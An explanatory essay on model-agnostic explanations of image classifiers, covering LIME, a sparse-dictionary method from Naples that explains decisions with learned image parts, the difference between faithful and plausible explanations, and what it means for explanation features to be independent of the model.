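# Intermediate-level concept features for model-agnostic explanations of classifiers

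## Classifiers, explanations and the level at which they are given

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on its list, such as "fox", "wolf" or "cat". The scores are usually probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's decision. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave a picture to Inception, an image classifier from Google, which returned scores of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar in the picture was acoustic, and we cannot tell from the three scores what caused the mistake.

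In that respect the classifier is a black box. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute this to the chain of non-linear operations between the pixels and the final score. An explanation method is also said to treat a classifier as a black box when it only sends inputs to the classifier and reads the outputs, even if the inner workings are open to inspection. Such a method is model-agnostic, meaning it works on a neural network, on a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, on future classifiers.

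Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the classifier called a particular picture a fox, while a global explanation covers a whole class or dataset, such as what the classifier relies on for foxes in general. The two can differ. For example, the tail might contribute most to the score in most fox pictures but play no part in a close-up of the head.

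### Three answers to "why is this a fox?"

When a classifier labels a picture "fox", someone may ask why. *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, University of Naples Federico II, 2020) compares three kinds of answer by how much work each leaves to the person asking.

One kind of explanation is a relevance map, which gives every pixel a relevance score for how much it contributed to the output "fox". Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

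Layer-wise relevance propagation is a well-known way to compute such a map. It starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to the conservation of current at a junction in an electrical circuit.

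The procedure needs access to the layers, so it is not model-agnostic. Apicella and colleagues have a different complaint, that the heatmap shows a bright patch near the top of the picture but leaves the reader to work out that it is an ear and not the branch behind it.

Another answer is a picture of a typical fox, with the comment that the input looks like it. The reader then has to pick out the parts of the typical fox and match them with the parts of the fox in the input.

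Apicella and colleagues prefer the answer that lists the tail, the nose and the ears. They call these middle-level features, and we call them intermediate-level features here. They are parts or properties of an input that a person recognises, larger than a pixel and smaller than the whole example. With this answer, the reader doesn't have to do the search and the matching, and can judge directly whether these are good reasons.

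The fox comparison is an argument rather than an experiment, but two studies with human participants are relevant to it. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) interviewed twenty users of Merlin, a bird identification app, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Many found the heatmaps too coarse, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. Several complained that photos of similar birds did not show which features had mattered. The favourite of fourteen of the twenty was the version that drew boxes round the relevant parts of the bird in the user's own photo. Participants also liked lists of named parts with scores, although one was unsure whether a score of 1.7 was good.

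Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, found more trouble with such lists in another study that used birds and mock-ups. Static lists of named parts confused 16 of 24 participants. Letting participants hover over a name to see the part's place in the photo, or over a highlighted region to see its name, helped, and they rated that version the easiest for connecting pixels with meaning. However, their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. Explanation by parts therefore seems to reduce the reader's work without eliminating it. Because both teams used mock-ups, their results concern how people read explanations, not whether an explanation is true of any classifier.

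### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) still count it among the most prominent model-agnostic methods in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey largely about its known problems and the many variants that try to fix them. LIME explains a decision in terms of regions of the picture, which it finds without using the classifier. With the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, it runs on the fox picture as follows.

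1. Cut the picture into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. A segmentation algorithm does this from colour and position alone, and typically produces somewhere under a hundred pieces. With luck, one of them is an ear.
2. Write the picture as a string of ones, one for each superpixel. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe such a string as an interface between the data a computer handles and the chunks of information a person can digest.
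3. Make 1,000 variants of the picture. For each variant, flip a coin for every superpixel. Heads leaves it alone. Tails turns its 1 into a 0 and paints the region over, with grey in the 2016 paper and with the region's own average colour in the software. (Painting over is a crude stand-in for removal, with faults of its own.)
4. Send every variant to the classifier and record the score for "fox".
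5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the strings of ones and zeros, with variants closer to the original picture counting for more.
6. Read the weights. A large positive weight means that the superpixel pushed the score towards "fox". The software usually highlights the top five.

Step 5 is ordinary weighted least squares, apart from a small penalty on large weights. Write $z_i$ for the string of variant $i$, with an extra 1 for the constant term, and $y_i$ for its fox score. LIME then looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

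$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the share of superpixels that variant $i$ has lost and $\nu$ is a width, 0.25 by default. A variant that has lost a tenth of its superpixels gets $\pi_i \approx 0.98$, one that has lost half gets about 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets about 0.02. Because of the coin flips, most variants have lost roughly half.

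The fitted formula is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one picture and whose weights serve as the explanation. It need not imitate the classifier on other pictures. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, so it can also explain classes that the classifier considered less likely than its top prediction. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short introduction for practitioners, shows a photo of a tree frog to which Inception gave some probability of being a pool table. The superpixels supporting "pool table" covered the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

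Garreau and Mardaoui show that when LIME draws very many variants and counts them all equally, a superpixel's weight is the average score over the variants that keep it minus the average score over the variants that hide it. If the fox score averages 0.60 with the left ear visible and 0.35 with it painted over, the ear's weight is 0.25.

The weight LIME gives a superpixel depends on the segmentation as well as on the classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui study a toy classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is the fox's ear and LIME paints hidden regions black. If the ear lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. With the same classifier, if the segmentation splits the ear over three superpixels, each gets about a quarter. This is because keeping one piece raises the output only when the other two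 are visible too, which happens in one variant out of four. In general, $p$ pieces get about $1/2^{p-1}$ each.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units of an explanation changes the explanation, so the choice of units deserves as much thought as the scoring method. Superpixels can split one structure or merge several, and they have no counterparts from one image to the next, which makes it hard to build a global explanation out of local ones. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues could combine the weights of the same word across documents, but they left the equivalent step for images to later work. Apicella and colleagues raise the same objection to superpixels and instead use a dictionary of image parts, learned from data and common to all images. The units in *MorphoSHAP* are shapes with a size and a geometric label, so "large elongated structure"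 means the same thing in every image, though a reader may not recognise a fox's tail from that description.

### Faithful and easy to understand

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Ease of understanding is a third property, since a reader can understand an explanation without finding it convincing.

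Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The true explanation of its predictions was therefore easy to understand and discredited the classifier. An explanation citing the muzzle and ears would have been just as easy to understand and much more plausible, but false. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

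This is why the bird studies cannot show whether explanations by parts are faithful to the model. Merlin's users liked such explanations because, as one of them said, parts are "what a person looks for", which is a fact about people and not about the model. Two participants asked whether the app really recognised the parts first and then the bird, or whether a separate program wrote the list afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though every explanation would be false. Unfaithful explanations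 are most dangerous when someone acts on the stated reasons, as in their example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful account of it.

The cleanest way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one decision, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The workings of a large image classifier aren't known in advance, so researchers use indirect tests. One of them, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Adebayo and colleagues, is to scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it didn't depend on what the model had learned.

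An explanation can be compared with human annotations, for instance to check whether the highlighted region covers the fox. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that this comparison confirms the explanation only if the model already bases its answers on the right evidence. A faithful explanation of the husky classifier would fail the check. Many competing measures remain, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the choice among them as an open problem. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model does, Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no question with whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, on a given task and kind of input.

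Superpixels are computed from the image alone, and a person could list features such as "tail, nose, ears" before any classifier existed. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, count this independence from the classifier as an advantage. They warn of a "short-circuit" when the features that explain a classifier come from that same classifier, and they want readers to be able to choose the kind of feature that suits their knowledge and goals. The same features could then be used to explain other classifiers.

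But features fixed in advance may leave out the one the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". A list of present and absent superpixels cannot express this, because the tone is in all of them. A list of animal parts would likewise have missed the snow. This raises the question of what people gain, and what can go wrong, when they choose the features without looking at the model.

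## Explaining a decision with image parts learned from data

In July 2020, Apicella and colleagues published a dictionary method, an early and unusually complete attempt to explain a classifier with features chosen in advance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues had tested most of it the year before in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries*. The method is now of historical interest, since Apicella and colleagues ran it only on small greyscale images and soon moved on to other methods. But it defined "part of an image" precisely, and its faults are easier to see than those of larger, later systems.

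### Oracle, Interrogator and Mediator

Apicella and colleagues describe an explanation as an exchange between three parties. The Oracle is the classifier, which only needs to give an output that can be interpreted as the probability of each class given the picture. The Interrogator is the person who wants an explanation and asks either "why this class?" or "why this class and not that one?". The Mediator is a separate program that produces the answer using what they call background knowledge, which in their method is a dictionary of image parts.

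The general scheme leaves room for a Mediator with access to the Oracle's inner workings. In the 2020 method it has none, so the method is model-agnostic. (LIME would fit the scheme too, with superpixels as the background knowledge.)

The Mediator is therefore separate from the classifier it explains, so Apicella and colleagues describe its job as "advancing hypotheses" about which parts are likely to have influenced the output. The quality of these hypotheses depends on the parts in the dictionary and on the search that picks among them.

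### Learning the parts

The usual name for a part in such a dictionary is an atom. To learn the atoms, write each example picture as a column of pixel values (784 of them for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels), and set $n$ such columns side by side in a matrix $X$. The algorithm then looks for two matrices whose product comes close to $X$:

$$X \approx VH, \qquad V \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times k}, \quad H \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times n},$$

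where $d$ is the number of pixels and $k$ the number of atoms. Each column $v_i$ of $V$ is an atom. It has as many pixels as the input, so a person can look at it as a picture. Each column of $H$ lists how much of every atom goes into one of the example pictures. A single picture $x$ thus becomes a weighted sum, $x \approx Vh = h_1v_1 + \dots + h_kv_k$.

The Naples group factorised this matrix with a method that Hoyer (2004) developed in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*. It minimises the squared error $\lVert X - VH \rVert^2$ while keeping every entry of $V$ and $H$ non-negative and holding the atoms, the coefficients or both to a chosen degree of sparseness.

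The atoms behave like parts because the algorithm cannot use negative numbers. If it could subtract, it might build a 4 by taking a whole 9 and removing the bar that closes the top. The explanation would then count the whole 9 as an ingredient of the 4, which would make no sense to a person. Without subtraction, any ink that an atom adds stays in the picture, so an atom can only help to build pictures that contain all of its ink. The atoms that are useful for many pictures therefore tend to be strokes that those pictures share.

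This is a tendency and not a guarantee. Hoyer ran plain non-negative factorisation on two collections of face photographs. In one, the atoms were recognisable mouths, noses and eyes. In the other, where the faces were less carefully aligned, they were whole faces. The sparseness constraints are meant to fix this. For a vector $a$ with $m$ entries, Hoyer defines sparseness as

$$S(a) = \frac{\sqrt{m} - \sum_i |a_i| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sqrt{m} - 1},$$

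which is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 when only one of them differs from zero. A vector of 25 entries, five of them equal and the rest zero, scores about 0.69. When Hoyer raised the sparseness of the atoms from 0.5 to 0.75 on the badly aligned faces, the whole faces gave way to parts. But on the well-aligned collection, a setting of 0.2 for the atoms produced whole faces again, and so did a setting of 0.8 for the coefficients with the atoms left free. Hoyer says that the choice of what to make sparse has no general answer and must rest with the experimenter.

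In this method, an intermediate-level feature is a column of $V$, and its value for a given picture is the coefficient $h_i$. The sparseness setting makes the feature smaller than a whole example, but Apicella and colleagues warn that very sparse atoms become scattered points that nobody can read. They tried settings between 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the dictionaries with a good balance between sparseness and accuracy.

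They ask four things of a good dictionary:

1. It should rebuild the pictures with little error, so that it represents the data reliably.
2. It should need only a few atoms for each picture.
3. Each atom should itself be sparse, so that it captures a local part.
4. The atoms should differ from one another as much as possible.

The factorisation does not ensure the fourth property, because a dictionary can still hold several near-copies of one stroke. The search can then divide the weight among the copies, so an important stroke may appear several times with a small weight each time. Apicella and colleagues therefore started with 200 atoms, grouped them into 25 clusters using k-medoids, which represents each cluster by one of its members, and kept only the 25 representatives.

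However, reducing the dictionary to 25 atoms works against the first requirement. The paper had chosen 200 atoms because at least 100 principal components are needed to account for more than 95% of the variance in the data. Principal components give the lowest error of any linear reconstruction with the same number of components, so 25 atoms must lose more than 5% of the variance, and probably much more. The paper doesn't report the reconstruction error for the reduced dictionary.

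### Searching for an explanation

A dictionary can describe a picture without any classifier being involved. To bring the classifier in, Apicella and colleagues search for a set of coefficients that does three jobs at once, a procedure they call Explanation Maximization. For a picture $x$ that the classifier has assigned to class $c$, it looks for

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \ge 0} \; \log \Pr(c \mid Vh) \;-\; \lambda_1 \lVert Vh - x \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\, S(h).$$

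The probability term is high when the classifier is confident that the recomposed picture $Vh$ belongs to class $c$. The distance term penalizes differences from the original picture, and the sparsity term rewards using few atoms.

The minus sign in front of the distance corrects the 2020 paper, which has a plus sign there. In a maximisation, a plus sign would favour pictures as unlike $x$ as possible. It must be a misprint, because Apicella and colleagues write in the surrounding text that the recomposed picture should be "similar enough" to the input, and they used a minus sign in the 2019 version. The plus sign before $S(h)$ is correct, since Hoyer's measure rises with sparseness.

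The search itself goes as follows.

1. Start from random coefficients.
2. Compose the picture $Vh$ and submit it to the classifier.
3. Change the coefficients a little in the direction that raises the probability and reduces the distance.
4. Replace the result with the nearest non-negative vector of the required sparseness, using a projection step from Hoyer's algorithm.
5. Adjust the weights. $\lambda_1$ grows by 1% if the objective is still changing and shrinks by 1% if it has settled, and $\lambda_2$ is always $1-\lambda_1$.
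6. Repeat from step 2 until nothing much changes, then show the Interrogator the five atoms with the largest coefficients.

Step 3 is awkward for a method that treats the classifier as a black box, because the usual way to find the direction of steepest ascent is to compute gradients through the network, which requires access to its internals. The Mediator could instead estimate the gradients by changing one coefficient slightly at a time and resubmitting the picture, which would take about 25 extra queries per step with 25 atoms. Apicella and colleagues say only that any standard gradient method will do.

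### Why a 4 and not a 9?

People who ask for a reason often have an alternative in mind. Someone who disputes a classification wants to know why the system did not choose the class that they think is correct. An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation, and Apicella and colleagues obtain one by running the search twice on the same picture. The first run maximises the probability of the class that the classifier chose, $c^{*}$, and the second maximises the probability of a rival class $\bar c$:

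$$h_{\bar c} = \arg\max_{h \ge 0} \; \log \Pr(\bar c \mid Vh) \;-\; \lambda_1 \lVert Vh - x \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\, S(h).$$

(The printed formula here has a second error, $Vh + x$ instead of $Vh - x$.) By default, the rivals are the classes the classifier ranked next. The explanation is the difference between the two lists of atoms.

One example is a handwritten 4. The search for "4" returns several atoms in which a horizontal line crosses a vertical one. The search for "9" returns mostly different atoms, including another horizontal line at the top, which would close the upper part into the loop of a 9. The picture is therefore classified as a 4 rather than a 9 because it lacks this line. Similarly, a t-shirt differs from a jumper by having an atom with short sleeves instead of long ones.

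In the contrastive version, a difference between the two lists is some evidence about the classifier, which a single list is not. The paper does not discuss this advantage. Both searches start from the same picture and use distance and sparsity terms of the same form, so the lists should agree if the classifier has no influence on the outcome. However, two searches for "4" might also end with different atoms, because each search begins from random coefficients and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change separately in each run. Running the search for "4" several times would show how much of the difference between "4" and "9" is noise, but the paper reports no such comparison.

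### What the experiment covered

Apicella and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, as their Oracle. They trained it on two standard sets of greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), each with ten classes. It correctly classified 98.86% of the test digits and 91.43% of the test clothes.

They measured the explanations only to check the effect of reducing the dictionary from 200 atoms to 25. For ten random pictures, they computed the mean distance between the atoms in an explanation, which was 2.3 with the full dictionary and 2.8 with the reduced one. This confirms that the clustering removed near-copies, as expected, but it doesn't measure whether the explanations are true.

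The remaining evidence comes from visual inspection of the results. The paper shows explanations for five digits and five garments, all of which the network classified correctly. For a 2, the atoms show a diagonal line and a curve at the bottom. For trousers, they show a pair of legs and the top of the garment. Apicella and colleagues also repeated the search with a dictionary of very low sparseness (0.1) and found that no coefficient stood out, so there was no sensible way to choose which atoms to show.

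Misclassifications are a more informative test of an explanation than correct classifications. When a network recognises a 2, a list of the strokes in a 2 will look like a good explanation whatever the network relied on. The reader can't fill in the expected answer this way when the network has called a 2 a 7.

### Parts that would produce a "4" and parts that did

Apicella and colleagues interpret each coefficient as the atom's importance to the classifier's output, and they conclude that the selected parts are probably essential to the decision. The formula does not support this interpretation, since an atom can have a large coefficient just because it is needed to rebuild the picture.

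If a broken classifier assigned "4" a probability of 0.9 for every picture, the probability term would be constant, and the search would reduce to rebuilding the picture from a few atoms. Given a handwritten 4, the search would return a horizontal stroke and a vertical one. This explanation would look excellent even though the classifier's output doesn't depend on the picture.

LeNet-5 is not broken in this way, but any confident classifier has a milder form of the problem. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.99 adds 0.68 to the probability term, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01. So once the classifier confidently labels the recomposed picture a 4, distance and sparsity largely determine which atoms remain. Apicella and colleagues did not run the weight-scrambling test, which would have shown how strong this effect is.

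The method finds parts that would make the classifier output "4", but these need not be the parts of this picture that did. An atom may enter the explanation because it raises the probability of "4", even if the original picture contains little of it. The distance term discourages this without ruling it out. The explanation may also omit the part that led to the decision. Suppose the network classified a badly written 4 by a smudge in the corner, because many 4s in its training data had such a smudge, and the dictionary has no atom for smudges. If the network also classifies ordinary strokes as a 4, the search will find those strokes and leave the smudge out.

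Moreover, the classifier in the search receives only $Vh$, a rough copy of the original picture. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) returns to dictionaries of image parts without citing the Naples papers. Schnake and colleagues warn that feeding a classifier such a copy can change both its prediction and the strategy it uses to reach it. They avoid this by adding the remainder $x - Vh$ as one more atom, so that the classifier always works on the exact picture. The Naples method leaves out the remainder, which can't be negligible with only 25 atoms.

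A related worry is that the search optimises its pictures to get a particular response. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied images optimised from scratch to excite a chosen unit in a network, a technique from which Explanation Maximization descends. Even in networks that nobody had tampered with, these images activated largely different units from natural images. The effect may be much smaller for the pictures in the Naples method, which stay close to a real input and consist of plausible strokes, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test pictures of that kind.

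Some direct evidence comes from the Naples group itself. Three of the four authors took part in a follow-up a few months later. There Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020), in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, concede that explanations which use only inputs and outputs may have nothing to do with the particular response that they are supposed to explain. They compared the dictionary method with a new one that traces the output back through the network. The task was to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, with a network that was 94% accurate. They took the atoms in order of their supposed relevance, replaced the corresponding regions of the photograph with random pixels one after another, and recorded how far the score fell. With $f(x^{(k)})$ for the score after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the number of regions, the measure is

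$$\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

averaged over the photographs. A method that puts the truly important regions first gets a high value. The dictionary method got a lower value than its replacement, and to the researchers' eyes its explanations were also "more confused". They suggest as causes its ignorance of the network's inner state and the number of settings that the user has to choose.

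This fits the argument from the formula, but it isn't decisive. The researchers were comparing an old method of their own with a new one, they used a different algorithm to learn the atoms, and a face with random pixels in the middle is an odd input for a classifier.

The search may be more at fault than the atoms. Schnake and colleagues stamped a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature on every 6 in the MNIST training data, so that a network could learn to recognise a 6 by the mark. They learned a dictionary from the marked digits, used relevance scores traced back through the network to find the atoms whose influence fell on the marked area, and removed those atoms from the training pictures. Then they trained a new network and tested it on digits where the mark appeared equally often in every class. At best, the new networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy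 of networks trained on clean digits, after the removal of 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the atoms respectively. The researchers specified where the mark was, so the experiment did not test whether the procedure could discover it. The results do suggest that learned atoms can isolate something a network relies on, provided that the relevance scores come from the network and the dictionary comes from data containing the mark.

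### Who decides that an atom is understandable?

A computer can check all four requirements for a good dictionary without human input. But an intermediate-level feature is also supposed to be recognisable to people, and no term in the factorisation measures that.

Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no procedure for building dictionaries of understandable atoms. They say this is because the idea of an understandable atom is "imprecise and subjective", since what one person understands another may not. They settle for what they call the more modest goal of showing by experiment that existing algorithms do produce such atoms, but in the experiment they judged the atoms by looking at them themselves. In their conclusion, they accept that the lack of a standard criterion limits their approach, and add that it limits every other explanation method as well. In 2019 they had planned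 a study of how people perceive and interpret these explanations, but the 2020 paper does not report one.

The published examples show why it matters who interprets the atoms. One example is meant to explain why the network did not classify a picture of a 5 as a 7. According to the caption, the picture lacks a vertical line and a horizontal line, while the main text, discussing the same atoms, mentions a central horizontal line on the left side. The method's designers wrote both descriptions, and a reader who has only the atoms might well describe them differently again.

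A different difficulty with the clothing images is that the atoms with the largest coefficients for a sneaker show the shape of a shoe, which is hardly a part of a sneaker. This explanation is close to "because it looks like a typical sneaker", the answer Apicella and colleagues had set out to improve on. When they ask why the sneaker is not a sandal, the leading atoms are the same ones in a different order. Apart from the sparseness setting, the method has no rule for rejecting an atom that is too much like a whole example.

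Schnake and colleagues point out that atoms learned from data have no formula, which can make explanations harder to interpret, and they try two alternatives. One is a dictionary of Gabor filters, small striped patches that each have a known position, angle and scale. These properties define a filter's meaning exactly, regardless of how it looks to a viewer. However, about 10,000 filters rebuilt MNIST digits with nearly twice the error of 800 learned atoms (0.032 against 0.017), and few people would recognise a striped patch as part of a 4.

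The other alternative uses atoms measured in the laboratory. To explain why two mixtures of microbes have similar mass spectra, Schnake and colleagues used 1,104 reference spectra from 23 microbes that they had grown separately. Each atom is labeled with its microbe from the start, so nobody has to guess what it shows. Handwriting and clothes have no such reference library. The nearest substitute would be to show each atom to several people separately and keep only the atoms they all give the same name.

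## What it means for features to be independent of the model

"Independence" from the model can mean that the features are created without using the classifier, or that the scoring method needs only the classifier's outputs. These properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together. LIME's superpixels and the Naples group's dictionary of strokes are both created without the classifier, and both methods are meant to need only its outputs. But a method can have both properties, neither, or either one alone.

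### Where the features come from, and what the scoring needs

Within months of publishing the dictionary method, Apicella and colleagues in Naples published a follow-up that still took superpixels and atoms from outside the network. They scored these features by extending layer-wise relevance propagation one step beyond the pixels, to the features, so the method, like relevance propagation itself, is not model-agnostic. Their 2022 method works the same way. Its features are "computed independently from the ML classifier", as they write, but its scores still depend on the classifier.

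Apicella and colleagues gave up query-only scoring because they worried that it could miss the real cause of a decision, such as a background detail that also appeared in the training data. This example is weaker than it looks, because LIME hides each superpixel in about half of its variants of the picture, so the score would change whenever a background detail that drives it was hidden. The worry is more justified when the cause doesn't fit into a superpixel, or when the scores vary too irregularly across the variants for a linear formula to describe.

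Features can also depend on a classifier that is only queried, though this combination is less familiar. For example, the objective for learning a dictionary of image parts could include a term that rewards atoms whose coefficients predict the classifier's "fox" score. Computing this term takes only queries, but a different classifier would produce different atoms. For tables of numbers, Sokol and Flach similarly recommend bins whose edges follow the class. If that class is the model's own prediction, the bins are fitted to the model's outputs.

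For images, *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this independence. It uses Gemma 3, a Google language model that accepts images, to list the things visible in a picture. Other programs then find each thing and paint it out, and the fall in the classifier's score measures that thing's relevance. Up to this point, the features come from outside the classifier and the scoring needs only queries to it.

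But Russo and colleagues also rank the concepts by their influence on each classifier over many pictures and pick the top three. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, models that OpenAI and Google trained to match pictures with captions. The rankings for volleyball pictures differed between models. Hair influenced all of them, smiling faces influenced SigLIP and one version of CLIP, and "youth" influenced SigLIP. Anyone who used such a shortlist to explain how a model classifies new pictures would be using features chosen on the basis of that model's outputs, even though the words came from elsewhere.

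The remaining combination takes both the features and the scores from inside the model, as two well-known methods do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which finds a direction in one of the network's layers that corresponds to a concept such as "striped". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which groups pieces of pictures that the network represents as similar.

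| | Scoring needs only queries | Scoring needs the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Features come from outside the model** | LIME's superpixels; OCCAM's lists of visible things | The Naples group's superpixels, atoms and auto-encoder features, scored by relevance propagation |
| **Features come from the model** | Bins or dictionaries fitted to the model's outputs; a shortlist of concepts chosen by their effect on the outputs | TCAV's concept directions; ACE's clusters |

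A method belongs in the top row of the table if its features stay the same when a different classifier that accepts the same pictures replaces the original. It belongs in the left column if its scoring program runs unchanged with any such classifier. The 2020 dictionary method is in the top row, but it is in the left column only if it estimates its gradients from repeated queries.

TCAV is a less obvious case. A person supplies photos of striped things, which could still be used if the model were replaced. But TCAV scores a direction in one of the model's layers, and that direction would not carry over to a new model, so TCAV goes in the bottom row. Someone who regards the photos as the concept could reasonably put it higher.

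### Degrees of independence

The replacement test checks whether features depend on the model's internals or its outputs. Dependence on internals is easy to spot, because the program that makes the features has to load the network. Dependence on outputs can go unnoticed when a person introduces it. For example, a researcher might start with a list of animal parts, notice that the husky classifier fails on snowy pictures, and add "snow" to the list. The new list is better, but it now depends on the outputs of this classifier and may lack the cue that another classifier relies on.

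A feature set can pass the replacement test even if it and the classifier come from the same training data or the same earlier model.

The atoms of the 2020 dictionary came from the same collections of digit and clothing pictures as the classifier's training data. Apicella and colleagues suggest that in some special domains a suitable dictionary might come from any data, but in general they expect to need "a certain degree of overlap" with the data that trained the classifier. Their 2022 experiments also had this overlap, since they trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it, on part of a collection of face photographs and fine-tuned the classifier on part of the same collection.

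It helps if the data used to learn the dictionary overlaps with the data being classified, because the dictionary may otherwise lack atoms for relevant features. A dictionary learned from digits has no atom for a sleeve, and one learned from clean digits would have had no atom for the marks that Schnake and colleagues added to their images of 6s.

However, a factorisation of the classifier's training data can separate two parts of an image only if they sometimes occur apart. If every wolf in the data stands on snow, legs and snow may end up in a single atom, and an explanation that uses this atom cannot show which of the two the classifier relies on. The classifier was trained on the same pictures and may also have failed to separate the two, so the explanation is likely to be unclear where the distinction matters. Superpixels avoid this problem because the segmentation algorithm does not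 learn from the classifier's data.

Independence is harder to judge when the features and the model share an origin. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, take their concepts from CLIP. For example, they get a "harbour" vector by averaging the CLIP text encoder's outputs for a few captions about a harbour. To explain an ordinary classifier such as VGG19, they learn a linear map between its internal vectors and CLIP's. Then they look for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction, or whose erasure changes it. For pictures of ships, one such set is "harbour" alone.

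But one of the classifiers they explain is CLIP itself. Used as a classifier, CLIP compares the vector of the picture with the vector of each class name. Write $z$ for the picture, $t$ for the word "ship" and $c$ for "harbour", all of length 1, so that the score for "ship" is $z \cdot t$. One of their erasure procedures replaces $z$ with the nearest vector at right angles to $c$, which is $z - (z \cdot c)\,c$. Leaving aside some centring and rescaling, the score for "ship" then falls by

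$$(z \cdot c)\,(c \cdot t).$$

The factor $c \cdot t$ measures how closely CLIP's text encoder associates the words "harbour" and "ship", regardless of the picture. An explanation of this kind therefore partly describes word associations inside CLIP. It may well be faithful, since CLIP uses those associations to classify. But the meaning of "harbour" here depends on how CLIP's text encoder represents the word. If the encoder hardly separates harbours from boats, the reader cannot tell from the explanation. With VGG19, the concepts at least come from a different model.

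*OCCAM* contains a milder case, since Gemma 3, which proposes the concepts, uses an image encoder from the SigLIP family, and SigLIP is one of the classifiers that Russo and colleagues explain. If this shared ancestry made Gemma better at proposing concepts SigLIP relies on, removing those concepts should hurt SigLIP the most, but it hurt SigLIP the least. With its three most influential concepts removed, SigLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, while the four versions of CLIP fell from between 64% and 77% to about 8%. This comparison shows no sign of an effect of ancestry, though five models are too few to rule one out.

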